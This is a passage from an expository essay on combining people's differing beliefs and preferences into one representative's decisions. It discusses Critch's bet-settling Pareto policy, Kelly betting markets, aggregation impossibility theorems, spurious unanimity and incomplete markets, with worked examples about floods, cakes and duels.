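This is Bayes' rule, with a bettor's share of the wealth in place of the prior probability that the bettor is right. At a price of 0.55, Ruth stakes about 56 percent of her wealth on a flood, and Carl stakes about 45 percent of his on no flood. If the flood comes and both make the same forecasts for the next winter, the price rises to about 0.66, because Ruth now has more money to bet.

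The market can therefore learn even if none of its members do. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs, who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. No bettor changed their mind, but over 150 rounds the price closely followed the proportion of rounds in which the event had occurred. After 15 rounds, the event had occurred 10 times, and the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was close to 2/3. The distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the beliefs of a single Bayesian who had started with no opinion and watched the same 15 rounds.

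They also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the events come about. Their measure of error is *log loss*, which is the log score with its sign reversed, added up over the rounds. If the market's total loss is $L$ and bettor $i$'s is $L_i$, that bettor's final share of the wealth is $w_i e^{L-L_i}$. A share can't exceed one, so

$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

If 100 bettors start with equal wealth, the market's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most 4.6, no matter how many rounds they play. Over 150 rounds, that is at most about 0.03 per round.

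This guarantee is a good reason to let accurate members count for more in a forecast, but it concerns only the accuracy of the price. Wealth and influence are different quantities, and they match here only because utility is logarithmic. If Ruth and Carl had the more cautious utility function with $g = 2$ and equal Pareto weights, Ruth would have about 62 percent of the goods after a flood. Her weight under Critch's rule would still be 0.73, because that weight applies to her utility, not her goods.

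### Forecasting skill and whose interests count

Suppose, after the flood, the council can afford either a playground that would bring Ruth 1 unit of utility or a boat ramp that would bring Carl 2. With equal weights, the representative would build the ramp. With the new weights, the playground scores 0.73 and the ramp 0.55, so the representative would build the playground. Ruth's better flood forecast is irrelevant to who needs a playground or a ramp. Carl also loses influence just when the flood has damaged his house.

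Small differences in accuracy can have large effects if they persist. Suppose Ruth gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day and Carl gives it 0.6. If it rains on 40 of the next 50 days, Ruth's weight relative to Carl's grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^{40}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 97.$$

If they started with equal weights, Carl would then have about 1 percent of the influence over all the representative's later decisions, including those unrelated to the weather.

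That happens because neither of them learns from the rain. Suppose instead that Ruth starts as though she had already seen four wet days out of five, and Carl three out of five, and that each always forecasts the proportion of wet days so far, including those five. Their first forecasts are still 0.8 and 0.6. But after the same 50 days, Carl keeps about 43 percent of the weight, because their forecasts soon become so similar that they have little left to bet on. Under the theorem, then, members lose the most weight when they are confident enough to ignore the evidence.

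Critch doesn't recommend using the rule as it stands. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he described the theorem as partly a negative result, because the bets it requires can turn out badly for people. For example, he might have agreed to the interview because he thought the recording service protected privacy, while Filan knew that it didn't, and Critch would then have suffered for his mistake. A machine that follows an efficient policy settles a bet like this at every step. Critch thought the most likely misuse, though still improbable, was that someone would simply apply the formula and many people would sign up because their mistaken beliefs made it look good.

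Critch studies efficiency because he wants people to cooperate. Two countries might build rival AI systems and race each other if neither finds a shared system attractive enough. Each will compare the shared plan with what it could get alone, and a wasteful plan is more likely to fall short. Letting the countries bet on their disagreements makes the plan look better to both, but it favours the one with more accurate beliefs. Critch told Filan that fairness should constrain such plans, though he had no theorem showing how to balance fairness and efficiency.

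With fixed weights, Alice and Bob can't both expect 27 from the cake. How much they lose by accepting 20 depends on whether we should count expected gains that exist only because their beliefs contradict each other.

### Members who learn from one another

Critch notes that treating a disagreement as settled is unrealistic if some members have evidence that others haven't seen. If Ruth knows that Carl has tide records she hasn't seen, she will want to see them before agreeing to a policy. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her starting weight in exchange, but he leaves the design of such trades to later work. He also told Filan that people change their beliefs just by thinking longer, which the model doesn't allow for. This is one reason to treat beliefs differently from preferences. A designer can generally leave people's preferences alone, but can reduce unfair bets by helping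 members share what they know before the machine starts.

Members might also keep learning after it starts. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider bettors who stake only a fraction $\lambda$ of what the Kelly rule recommends. Such a bettor behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor with the belief

$$p' = \lambda\,p + (1-\lambda)\,p_m,$$

so betting cautiously is equivalent to partly trusting the market. There is good reason for that trust, since in one online forecasting contest the simple average of the forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants.

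With $\lambda = 0.2$, Ruth would bet as though her probability were 0.6, and Carl as though his were 0.5. A flood would then change their shares to about 0.55 and 0.45, instead of 0.73 and 0.27. But when Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with this value of $\lambda$, the price was less steady. It behaved like an average weighted toward recent events and kept fluctuating after the true frequency had become clear.

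In standard models of such markets, the most accurate trader eventually holds all the wealth. *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) shows that trusting the market price can prevent this. In one example, the true probability of an event is 0.5, and two traders hold opinions of 0.4 and 0.7. Each forms a belief by giving 20 percent weight to their own opinion and 80 percent to the market's probability.

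If the first trader has nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 0.4. The second trader's belief is then about 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46, which is closer to the truth than the price is, so the second trader gains wealth. If the second trader has nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 0.7 and the first trader's belief is about 0.64, so the first trader gains wealth. Both traders therefore keep some wealth, and over time the price is more accurate than either opinion alone.

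This only works if the members' errors point in opposite directions and they trust the price enough. If the second trader gave 90 percent weight to their own opinion of 0.7, their belief would never fall below 0.67, even when the first trader set the price, and they would eventually lose everything. If only the less accurate trader trusted the price, both would survive, but the price would be no more accurate than the other trader. Dindo and Massari also show that if traders with errors on both sides of the truth trust the price almost completely, the market's probability becomes almost exactly right, though this may take a long time.

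A representative could apply the same formula to its members' forecasts to protect them from losing influence quickly. If Ruth and Carl trust the pooled forecast, the adjusted forecasts are their beliefs, and the policy is still efficient. If they don't, the designer is limiting bets that both want to make. The town might reasonably accept that limit to keep Carl's interests from losing nearly all their weight.

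### Keeping the losers in the agreement

After the robot finds a red cake, Bob gets nothing. He agreed to this beforehand, but he would now prefer to start again with equal weights, which would give him half. Critch and Russell say that contracts that settle bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examined this problem in a small simulation. A machine moved around a grid with two kinds of goal, one for each member. The first member believed that every move would go as intended. The second believed that the ground was slippery and each move had a 20 percent chance of going wrong. Desai and colleagues computed an efficient policy from these beliefs and ran it in two versions of the grid, one matching each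 member's beliefs.

In the world without slipping, the machine headed for the second member's goal for eight successful moves, then turned towards the first member's goal. The first member had given each success a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8, so from equal weights the first member's weight would have risen to about 0.86. In the slippery world, the first move went wrong. The first member had considered that impossible, so their weight fell permanently to zero. An overconfident member can dominate a market or a logarithmic pool, but under Critch's rule they lose all their influence if an event they had ruled out happens even once.

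Desai and colleagues estimated the losing member's expected reward by running 100 simulations from each point on the machine's path, using that member's own model of the world. The second member's expected reward stayed high until the machine turned away, and then fell sharply. The first member's expected reward collapsed as soon as the machine slipped. Desai and colleagues note that members in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The simulations show when the temptation would arise, but they can't show whether people would act on it, because the simulated members had no way to leave.

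Critch also notes that the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights or guarantee that each member does better than they would alone. Even a policy that makes joining worthwhile for everyone at the start can later leave someone worse off than they would be outside the agreement.

The members also still live in the world where the machine acts, which Critch and Russell leave to future work. Carl could campaign to replace the representative or refuse to pay for its projects. If the machine learns about floods from a river gauge, either member could gain influence by tampering with the gauge. A town could limit these problems by restricting how far weights can move or by renegotiating them every few years. Members would then give up some of the gains they expected from betting, but they would have less reason to leave.

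### Paying for honest forecasts

The machine also needs to know what its members believe. In the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), a referee for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, argues that nobody would gain by lying because accurate forecasts bring influence. Critch had been more doubtful, and listed honest reporting among the problems still to solve.

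The cake example shows why he was right to worry. Suppose Alice is 90 percent sure the cake is red but tells the robot she has no idea, while Bob honestly says he is 90 percent sure it is green. If the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.5 and Bob's by 0.1, so Alice still gets all of it. If it is green, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, which are close enough that the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Bob expects only 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than he would get from always sharing. Lying helps Alice because it gives her enough influence to get a share of a green cake, and the influence she loses if the cake is red is more than she needed.

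Another referee thought that people might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. The referee also doubted that people would insist on an efficient policy, since they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours someone else. In the simulation, the members' beliefs and goals were written into the program, so it didn't test whether a machine could learn them from people. Critch told Filan that by 2020 individual researchers had taken an interest in the theorem, but there had not been much follow-up work.

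A designer could instead reward good forecasts with money and leave the weights on members' interests unchanged. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes such a system for combining language models' forecasts. Each model reports a probability and chooses how much to wager, and its payoff depends on how its score compares with a baseline set by the other models. A model does best by reporting its real belief and wagering more the further its expected score is above the baseline, or nothing if it isn't above. This holds even when the models have different beliefs and no access to one another's.

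The result assumes that forecasters care only about their payoffs. Carl also cares whether the council builds a wall, so he might accept a small loss on a false forecast to influence the decision. To prevent this, the payments would have to outweigh his stake in the outcome, which could be expensive for someone with a waterfront house. Even so, Carl would be risking money on his forecasts rather than his say in whether the town builds a boat ramp.

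## Should the representative honour agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs?

If Ruth and Carl earn only money for accurate forecasts, their weights can stay fixed and the representative can act on one pooled forecast. It then has a single belief and a single utility function. It sometimes overrules members who agree with each other, as it did when it averaged their forecasts and built a wall that neither wanted. With equal weights, it would have left the wall unbuilt if it had put the probability of a flood below about 0.51. But whatever probability it uses, it will violate the ex ante Pareto principle in some other decision, unless it copies Ruth or Carl.

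### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose the council can promise to repair Ruth's road if there is a flood, or promise to repair it if there isn't. Ruth thinks a flood is likely, so she prefers the first promise. Carl never uses the road, so he is indifferent. The strong Pareto principle therefore requires the representative to prefer the first promise, which means giving a flood a probability above 0.5. The council faces the same choice about Carl's pier, which Ruth never uses. Carl thinks a flood is unlikely, so he prefers the promise to repair the pier if there is no flood, and Ruth is indifferent. The principle therefore also requires the representative to give a flood a probability below 0.5.

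Comparing the promises with lottery tickets makes the contradiction sharper. Ruth prefers the promise of a repair after a flood to a lottery ticket for the same repair if the ticket's chance of winning is below 0.8, and she prefers the ticket if the chance is above 0.8. To rank these options as she does, the representative must assign a flood a probability of exactly 0.8, but to rank Carl's options as he does, it must assign exactly 0.3. Even a tiny difference between their probabilities would therefore cause the problem.

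Requiring only the weak Pareto principle doesn't remove the contradiction. If the council adds a small gift for Carl to whichever option Ruth prefers, both of them strictly prefer that option and the contradiction returns. The only way to avoid it is to give one member no weight. A representative that ignored Carl's interests could adopt Ruth's belief and satisfy the weak principle, because it would never reject anything Ruth strictly preferred.

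*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) summarises an impossibility theorem of this kind, published by the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979. They considered procedures that always maximise the group's expected utility, taking its belief only from the members' beliefs and its utility only from their utilities. They proved that any such procedure will sometimes choose an option when every member prefers another, unless one member dictates the group's belief. Mongin proved a similar theorem about rankings of options in 1995. If the members' beliefs and tastes differ enough, a representative that satisfies the weak principle must take its belief or its utility function from one member, and no representative can satisfy the strong principle. According to Brandl, later work found much the same result under weaker assumptions about rationality.

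A designer must therefore give up either the full Pareto principle or the idea that the representative has one belief and one utility function. Mongin reports that most writers would give up the Pareto principle because they think a representative ought to be rational. He points out that this argument is incomplete without a reason to hold a group's representative to the same standard of rationality as a person.

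### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, question the principle itself with an example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is 85 percent sure that he will win, so each expects

$$0.85 \times 1 - 0.15 \times 5 = 0.10,$$

which is better than no duel. At even odds, each would expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.

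No shared belief could make both men want to fight. The first would want to fight only if his chance of winning were above 5/6, and the second only if that same chance were below 1/6. If the representative counts their utilities equally, the total is −4 whoever wins, so it would stop the duel whatever it believed about the men's skill. Yet the ex ante Pareto principle requires it to prefer the duel.

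Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. They credit a similar example to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who wrote in 1968 about a panel of experts. Every expert may prefer option *a* to option *b*, even though their average probabilities and average utilities together favour *b*. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer.

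Gilboa and colleagues propose that agreement should bind the representative only when the members give the same probability to every outcome of the options they are comparing. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the representative must be indifferent too. They prove that a representative meets this condition exactly when its belief $P_0$ and its utility $U_0$ have the form

$$P_0 = \sum_i v_i P_i, \qquad U_0 = \sum_i w_i U_i,$$

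where the belief weights $v_i$ sum to one.

The formula for utility follows from Harsanyi's theorem, which assumed agreed probabilities. The formula for belief is more surprising, because the condition doesn't directly cover events whose probabilities members disagree about. The proof starts with an event to which every member gives a probability of one half. Everyone is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't, so the representative must be indifferent too, and must also give the event a probability of one half.

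Next, suppose every member thinks events $E$ and $F$ are equally likely, but the representative thinks $E$ is more likely. If events can be divided finely enough, some event consists of half of $E$ and half of the complement of $F$. Every member gives this event a probability of one half, but the representative gives it more, which the first step ruled out. So the representative's probability for an event can depend only on the members' probabilities for it, and a similar argument shows that this dependence is linear.

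As in Harsanyi's original theorem, the weights may be negative. The condition also doesn't protect Ruth and Carl from the unwanted wall, because they disagree about the chance of a flood. Gilboa and colleagues still find the result encouraging, because they worry that a ruling party could use the impossibility theorems as an excuse to ignore minorities.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The duellists agree on what to do only because their differences in belief and taste cancel out. Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. His main example is a poor country that could have a free bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens want to escape the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international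 organisation shouldn't treat their unanimity as a reason to pay for it.

His argument has three premises. Someone who decides for a group needs reasons for a decision, a bare preference isn't a reason, and the decision-maker may use only the members' preferences and the reasons behind them. When the members' reasons contradict each other, the decision-maker would need another principle to choose between them, which the third premise rules out. The agreement therefore has no force, but that doesn't make the opposite decision right, since the organisation might still find good grounds for building the bridge.

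Mongin extends the argument to cases where nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin thinks this agreement is spurious too. That seems to go too far, since coalitions and ordinary trades often depend on people wanting the same thing for different reasons. Both groups will get what they expect, whereas at least one duellist must be badly wrong about his chances. The objection is much stronger when an agreement depends on contradictory beliefs than when it depends only on different tastes.

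### The case for honouring the agreement

One reason to honour even a spurious agreement is that the members consented to it. Mongin accepts that a unanimous decision by citizens has democratic authority, but he treats this as a separate principle because a decision isn't the same as a preference. Some voters might join a unanimous vote for a candidate they dislike, perhaps for tactical reasons. His objection to spurious agreement therefore has less force when people have actually voted. The representative can question Ruth and Carl's reasons if it merely infers that they both dislike the wall, but it needs a much stronger justification to build the wall if they have heard each other's reasons and voted against it.

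There is also an argument from autonomy, which the road and pier illustrate better than the duel. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers a condition called *Liberalism*, under which the representative must follow a member's opinion in any choice that affects only that member, such as the colour of their shirt. A representative with one belief can't meet this condition for members who disagree about the odds. If it thinks a flood is likely, it will overrule Carl about his own pier. Nobody has bet against anyone else here, so the objection to the duel doesn't justify overruling him.

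Members may also refuse to join a system that ignores their beliefs, which was Critch's reason for studying efficient policies. Suppose Alice and Bob each expect 22 units of utility from competing for the cake without the robot. They would reject a robot that always shares the cake, which gives each of them 20, but accept one that settles their bet, from which each expects 27.

However, the bet has the same flaw as the duel. Alice and Bob get a total of 40 if they share the cake, but only 30 if one of them gets all of it, whatever its colour. The system attracts them both by promising gains that they can't both receive. That could still be worthwhile if the alternative were a costly fight, but then the benefit would come from avoiding the fight. A designer should first look for a way to persuade them to join without destroying value.

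### A representative without a separate belief

The policy that settles members' bets satisfies the full Pareto principle because it gives up having a single belief. With equal starting weights, it scores a plan for Ruth and Carl by

$$0.8\,U_R(\text{flood}) + 0.3\,U_C(\text{flood}) + 0.2\,U_R(\text{no flood}) + 0.7\,U_C(\text{no flood}).$$

The representative promises to repair Ruth's road if there is a flood, because 0.8 is greater than 0.2, and Carl's pier if there isn't, because 0.7 is greater than 0.3. Each member gets the promise they prefer.

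We can't say from these choices how likely the representative thinks a flood is. The choices fit a probability of 0.5, with a utility function of $1.6U_R + 0.6U_C$ after a flood and $0.4U_R + 1.4U_C$ otherwise. With different utility functions, they fit any other probability strictly between 0 and 1. The theorems don't apply, because they assume that the representative's preferences reveal a unique belief. Most decision theory assumes that a person values an outcome equally whichever state produces it, and this assumption lets us separate beliefs from values. This representative violates it, because it cares more about Ruth after a flood than after a dry winter.

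Brandl describes a similar rule by the economist Yves Sprumont. It rescales each member's utility from 0 to 1, then adds up the members' expected utilities, each calculated from that member's own beliefs. The rule satisfies the full Pareto principle, so a representative that follows it must also arrange the duel. No choice of weights could prevent this, because both men expect to gain.

### Narrower versions of the principle

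Several economists have looked for a condition that excludes the duel but ignores fewer agreements than Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Billot and Qu, 2020) proposes a *belief-proof* Pareto condition, which counts an agreement only if it holds under beliefs that society could consider reasonable. In the version in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), the members imagine exchanging beliefs, so Ruth and Carl must each still prefer the option under the other's probabilities.

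*No-betting Pareto dominance*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed with Larry Samuelson in 2014, is easier to satisfy. As Brandl explains it, all members must prefer the option given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief that would lead them all to prefer the option if they all held it. That belief needn't be accurate or one that any member actually holds.

The table shows whether each condition requires the representative to follow the members' preference. The last column is Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition.

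| What the members prefer | Full Pareto | No-betting | Belief-proof | Agreed odds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting the duel | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leaving the flood wall unbuilt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Promising the road repair after a flood | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Building a wall that costs each member 5 units instead of 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ruth and Carl's agreement against the original wall passes the no-betting test because both would oppose the wall if they shared any flood probability below 0.36. It fails the belief-proof test because Carl would want the wall if he shared Ruth's probability of 0.8. Their agreement on the cheaper wall passes both tests, since even at a probability of 0.3, the expected flood loss without a wall is 6 units for Ruth and 15 for Carl.

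The no-betting condition gives the most sensible answers in these examples, but it doesn't remove the impossibility, because it still requires the representative to follow Ruth about her road and Carl about his pier, and no single belief allows both. So the condition is more useful for checking particular proposals than for constructing the representative's belief. A council could use it to check whether any shared view of the risks would support what everyone says they want.

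Billot and Qu's condition removes the impossibility. They prove that it is equivalent to averaging the members' beliefs and tastes separately. But the representative may then overrule Ruth and Carl about the original wall, and either of them about their own property. Qu says a related criterion for controversial trades can justify "benevolent paternalism".

### Fixing the weights

Neither Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition nor the belief-proof condition determines the weights. Brandl points out that if there are at least as many members as outcomes, nearly any utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities for some choice of weights, so saying that the representative uses such a sum rules out very little.

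Brandl's own theorem leaves no weights to choose, because only one rule satisfies its six axioms, except when all members have identical or exactly opposed tastes. That rule gives every member's belief equal weight and adds up members' utilities, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The most important axiom concerns a member who was indifferent between all options and then forms preferences. If the group was indifferent between two options, and the member's new belief gives the outcomes of both options the same probabilities as the group's belief did, the group must adopt the member's preference between them. Under another axiom, preferences over redundant options can't affect the ranking of the rest, where an option is redundant if every member considers it exactly as good as some option that remains. The other axioms are that nobody may impose their belief on the group, that all members count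 alike, and two technical conditions.

The proof needs at least three members and four outcomes, but the rule can also be applied to Ruth and Carl. The taxes cost Ruth 18/20 of her range and Carl 18/50 of his, a total of 1.26. Without the wall, their combined expected loss at a flood probability of 0.55 is 0.55 × 2 = 1.10, so the representative does not build it. Here, rescaling the utilities happens to produce the decision both want, by treating Carl's possible loss of 50 units as no more important than Ruth's loss of 20. The rule still violates the full Pareto principle in other cases. At 0.55, the representative would promise to repair Carl's pier only after a flood, which is the opposite of what he wants.

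*Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism* (Billot and Qu, 2022) keeps the Pareto principle but lets members revise their opinions, repeatedly replacing each with a weighted average of everyone's. Suppose Ruth gives half the weight to Carl's forecast, while Carl gives a quarter to Ruth's. After one round, Ruth's forecast is 0.55 and Carl's is 0.425, and both eventually settle at about 0.47. Carl then expects to lose about 23 units to flooding without the wall and wants it built, while Ruth still opposes it, so they no longer agree.

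This removes the contradiction between their beliefs, but it doesn't necessarily lead them to the truth. Carl has twice Ruth's influence on the final forecast because he is more stubborn, whether or not he knows more about floods. The model also doesn't help when members have already heard each other out and still disagree, as Ruth and Carl do in the original example.

### When agreement hides information

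Members can agree on a probability that their combined information shows to be wrong. Brandl illustrates this problem, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato call *complementary ignorance*, with a race between three horses that at first seem equally likely to win. One bet pays both members a dollar if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and another pays them a dollar if horse 3 wins. One member then learns privately that horse 1 can't run, and the other learns privately that horse 2 can't. Each now thinks either bet has a one-half chance of paying, so Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition requires the representative to be indifferent between them. Together, though, the members know enough to conclude that horse 3 is certain to win.

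A linear pool with equal weights gives horse 3 a probability of only one half, while the logarithmic pool gives it a probability of 1. The best solution is to let the two members talk to each other, which both have reason to do because they win or lose together.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, avoid the problem by using events whose probabilities hardly depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose Ruth and Carl disagree about how high the highest tide of the winter will be. Unless one of them has a very sharply concentrated belief, both will give a probability close to one in ten that the sixth decimal place of its height in metres is a 7. They agree even more closely about later decimal places. New information about the tide barely changes these probabilities.

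Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto condition only to gambles on such events. They show that the representative's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, though some weights may be zero. The condition doesn't restrict the representative's belief. A council could therefore take its utilities from the residents and its flood probability from a hydrologist.

They also give a separate condition for beliefs, which applies when every option leads to one of the same two outcomes and everyone agrees which is better. If each member has an exact belief, this condition requires the representative's belief to be a weighted average of the members' beliefs, but it doesn't restrict the representative's utility function. This brings back the problem in the horse example, because both bets lead to one of two payoffs that everyone ranks the same way. A designer who expects members to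 have private information should probably use only the first condition and settle the forecast separately. More generally, Pivato and Tchouante regard the choice of utility function as an ethical problem and the choice of belief as a problem about knowledge, and see no reason for one theorem to solve both.

### Members who are unsure of the odds

Exact probabilities may seem to cause the trouble. In Danan and colleagues' climate example, the French and British governments instead have ranges of probabilities, which overlap between 40 and 50 percent. In that model, a government prefers one policy to another only if the first is better at every probability in the government's range. Danan and colleagues proved that a representative can satisfy the full Pareto principle and give both governments positive weight as long as its own range lies within the overlap.

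Nakamura shows that this result depends on treating every probability in a range as equally plausible. In his model, each member has a function $c_i(p)$ that is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. The member considers option $f$ at least as good as option $g$ if, for every $p$,

$$E_p[U_i(f)] + c_i(p) \ge E_p[U_i(g)].$$

A less plausible probability can therefore block a change only if it makes the change look considerably worse.

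If every member has some interest that affects nobody else, the full Pareto principle requires the representative's utility to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights $w_i$. Its own function $c_0$ must satisfy

$$c_0(p) \ge w_i\,c_i(p)$$

for every member and every probability. This means that if a member with positive weight considers a probability less than fully plausible, the representative must too. But the representative has to consider at least one probability fully plausible. All the members with positive weight must therefore share a most plausible probability. If the French government's only most plausible figure is 45 percent and the British government's is 46, the representative has to ignore one of them, even if both governments take the whole range from 30 to 60 percent seriously. Nakamura leaves open whether a reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle would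 avoid this.

People who are unsure may also decline to compare two options. Kurata and Nakamura study a condition meant to respect this, under which the representative shouldn't say that one option is at least as good as another if no member is willing to say so. They show that the condition can create spurious unanimity even among members with the same range of probabilities.

In their example, the politicians Ann and Bob are considering a reform whose effects depend on which of two states occurs. Ann gains 30 in the first state and loses 70 in the second, and Bob's payoffs are reversed. The status quo gives each of them 0. They agree that the probability of the first state is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob won't say so either, because he expects to gain 10 at a probability of 0.2.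 The condition therefore forbids the representative from saying that the status quo is at least as good. Yet Ann and Bob together lose 40 under the reform in either state, so a representative that counts them equally must prefer the status quo.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that when each member has some interest that affects nobody else, this conflict usually forces the representative to follow one member's tastes. It can take several members' tastes into account only if those members share a single exact probability. But in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, where the probabilities are known and members are unsure of their own utilities, the same condition doesn't force the representative to follow one member.

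The conflict also disappears if the condition applies only when members have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. The representative can then combine everyone's utilities, but it has to keep a wide enough range of beliefs. Whichever plausible probability we pick from each member's range, some weighted average of those picks must be in the representative's range. This can prevent the representative from deciding. If Ann and Bob wanted the same outcomes but neither could say which of two budgets was better, the representative would also have to withhold judgement, even if the council had to pass one of them.

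## What fails when members cannot trade on everything they disagree about?

When members can't trade on every state, a representative can face a wide range of possible beliefs even if every member has an exact probability. Few towns have contracts for the height of the water or the length of a harbour closure, so the prices of the contracts that do exist are consistent with many different beliefs.

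### One price for two kinds of flood

Suppose there are three states: no flood, a small flood and a large flood. Residents can trade only money and a contract that pays one unit after any flood. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the representative be *risk-neutral*, so that an extra unit is worth the same to it in every state. The contract's price then equals the probability that it pays. At a price of 0.55,

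$$P(\text{small}) + P(\text{large}) = 0.55.$$

The council has to choose the height of a flood barrier. A low barrier stops only small floods, while a high one stops large ones too and costs 9 units more. If a large flood would do 60 units of damage behind the low barrier, the high one is worth building when the probability of a large flood is above 9/60 = 0.15. But the market price is consistent with any probability of a large flood from 0 to 0.55, so two representatives could fit the market equally well and choose different barriers.

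Zimper shows that prices cannot determine every probability when there are fewer assets than states. Two assets have one price ratio, but three states have two unknown probabilities, since the third follows from the other two. With $S$ states and $J$ assets, none of which the others can reproduce, prices leave $S-J$ probabilities undetermined. A town that distinguished ten water levels, twelve months and five lengths of harbour closure would have 600 states, so money and twenty different contracts would still leave 579 probabilities undetermined.

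The possible beliefs also depend on which assets people trade. If people could trade only a contract that paid one unit after a small flood and three after a large one, a price of 0.95 would be consistent with any overall flood probability from about 0.32 to 0.95. If they could trade both contracts at these prices, the probability of a large flood would have to be 0.2, and the council should build the high barrier.

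The members themselves don't agree on the missing prices, so observing the market more carefully wouldn't solve this problem. In a complete market, Ruth and Carl trade until they put the same value on one more unit in each state, despite their different beliefs. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025) explains that in an incomplete market, trading makes people's valuations agree only for things they can buy and sell. Ruth and Carl might both value the contract for any flood at 0.55, while Ruth would pay 0.35 for a claim on a large flood and Carl only 0.1.

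### Weights that depend on the state

Economists can still construct a representative for some of these markets. Jarrow and Larsson (2014), in *Informational Efficiency under Short Sale Constraints*, study markets in which nobody may sell an asset they don't own. If the prices could have come from a single trader who holds the whole supply, Jarrow and Larsson can build such a trader from a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as Negishi did, but the weights may have to differ from state to state.

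Suppose Ruth and Carl have logarithmic utility and agree about the chance of a flood, but can't trade at all. Ruth repairs flood damage, so she has 150 of the town's 200 units after a flood and 50 otherwise. Carl has the rest. After a flood, one more unit would raise Ruth's utility by about 1/150 and Carl's by about 1/50, so a planner would leave them as they are only if it gave Ruth's utility three times the weight of Carl's. Without a flood, it would have to reverse those weights. In a complete market, Ruth and Carl would have insured each other, and a planner could have used the same weights to justify leaving them as they were in both states.

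Under Critch's rule, weights also change with the state, but the changes depend on members' forecasts, and members want them. Here Ruth and Carl have the same forecast and would both prefer insurance. A representative using these weights would give Carl less weight after a flood only because he could not buy insurance.

Jarrow and Larsson also warn that the representative's utility function is far from unique. Their proof produces a family of representatives for the same prices, with coefficients of relative risk aversion anywhere between 0 and 1. A factor that varies with the state offsets the differences between them, so one can't infer from the prices how cautious the representative is. *On aggregation and representative agent equilibria* (Jarrow and Larsson, 2018) extends the approach to markets with fewer assets than states and to traders with different beliefs and information.

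Much less is possible with fixed weights. *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* finds that in automated exchanges, too, a representative fitted to one equilibrium generally doesn't fit others. *Incomplete-market CAPM equilibria in continuous time* (2024) finds an exception for traders with quadratic utility, but the approach breaks down for other utility functions. Quadratic utility works because it makes marginal utility linear, so if the traders share a belief, their individual conditions for holding each asset add up to the condition for one trader who owns everything, even if some states have no contract. But quadratic utility also implies that, beyond some level of wealth, more goods make a person worse off, so it is a poor general description of a town's residents.

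### The owners of a firm

A firm is the closest well-studied case of one agent acting for people who disagree. Its manager chooses what to produce on behalf of owners with different beliefs and needs. The usual textbook rule is to maximise the firm's market value, and if markets were complete and competitive, the owners would all agree with this rule.

Suppose Ruth and Carl each own half of a boatyard. It can specialise in repairs, which would earn 100 units if there is a flood and nothing otherwise, or in rentals, which would earn 100 units if there is no flood and nothing otherwise. A claim to one unit if there is a flood costs 0.55, and a claim to one unit if there is no flood costs 0.45. Carl votes for repairs even though he thinks a flood is unlikely. Rentals would give him 50 no-flood claims, but repairs would give him 50 flood claims, which he could sell for 27.5, enough to buy about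 61 no-flood claims. Ruth votes for repairs too. Both want the plan with the higher market value because they can trade the proceeds for whichever claims they prefer.

If they can't trade flood claims, each has to keep half of what the yard earns. Suppose the amounts are small enough that they can ignore risk. Ruth's half of the earnings from repairs is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 to her, and her half from rentals is worth 10. Carl's halves are worth 15 and 35 to him. Ruth now prefers repairs and Carl prefers rentals, and the manager has no market price for comparing the two plans.

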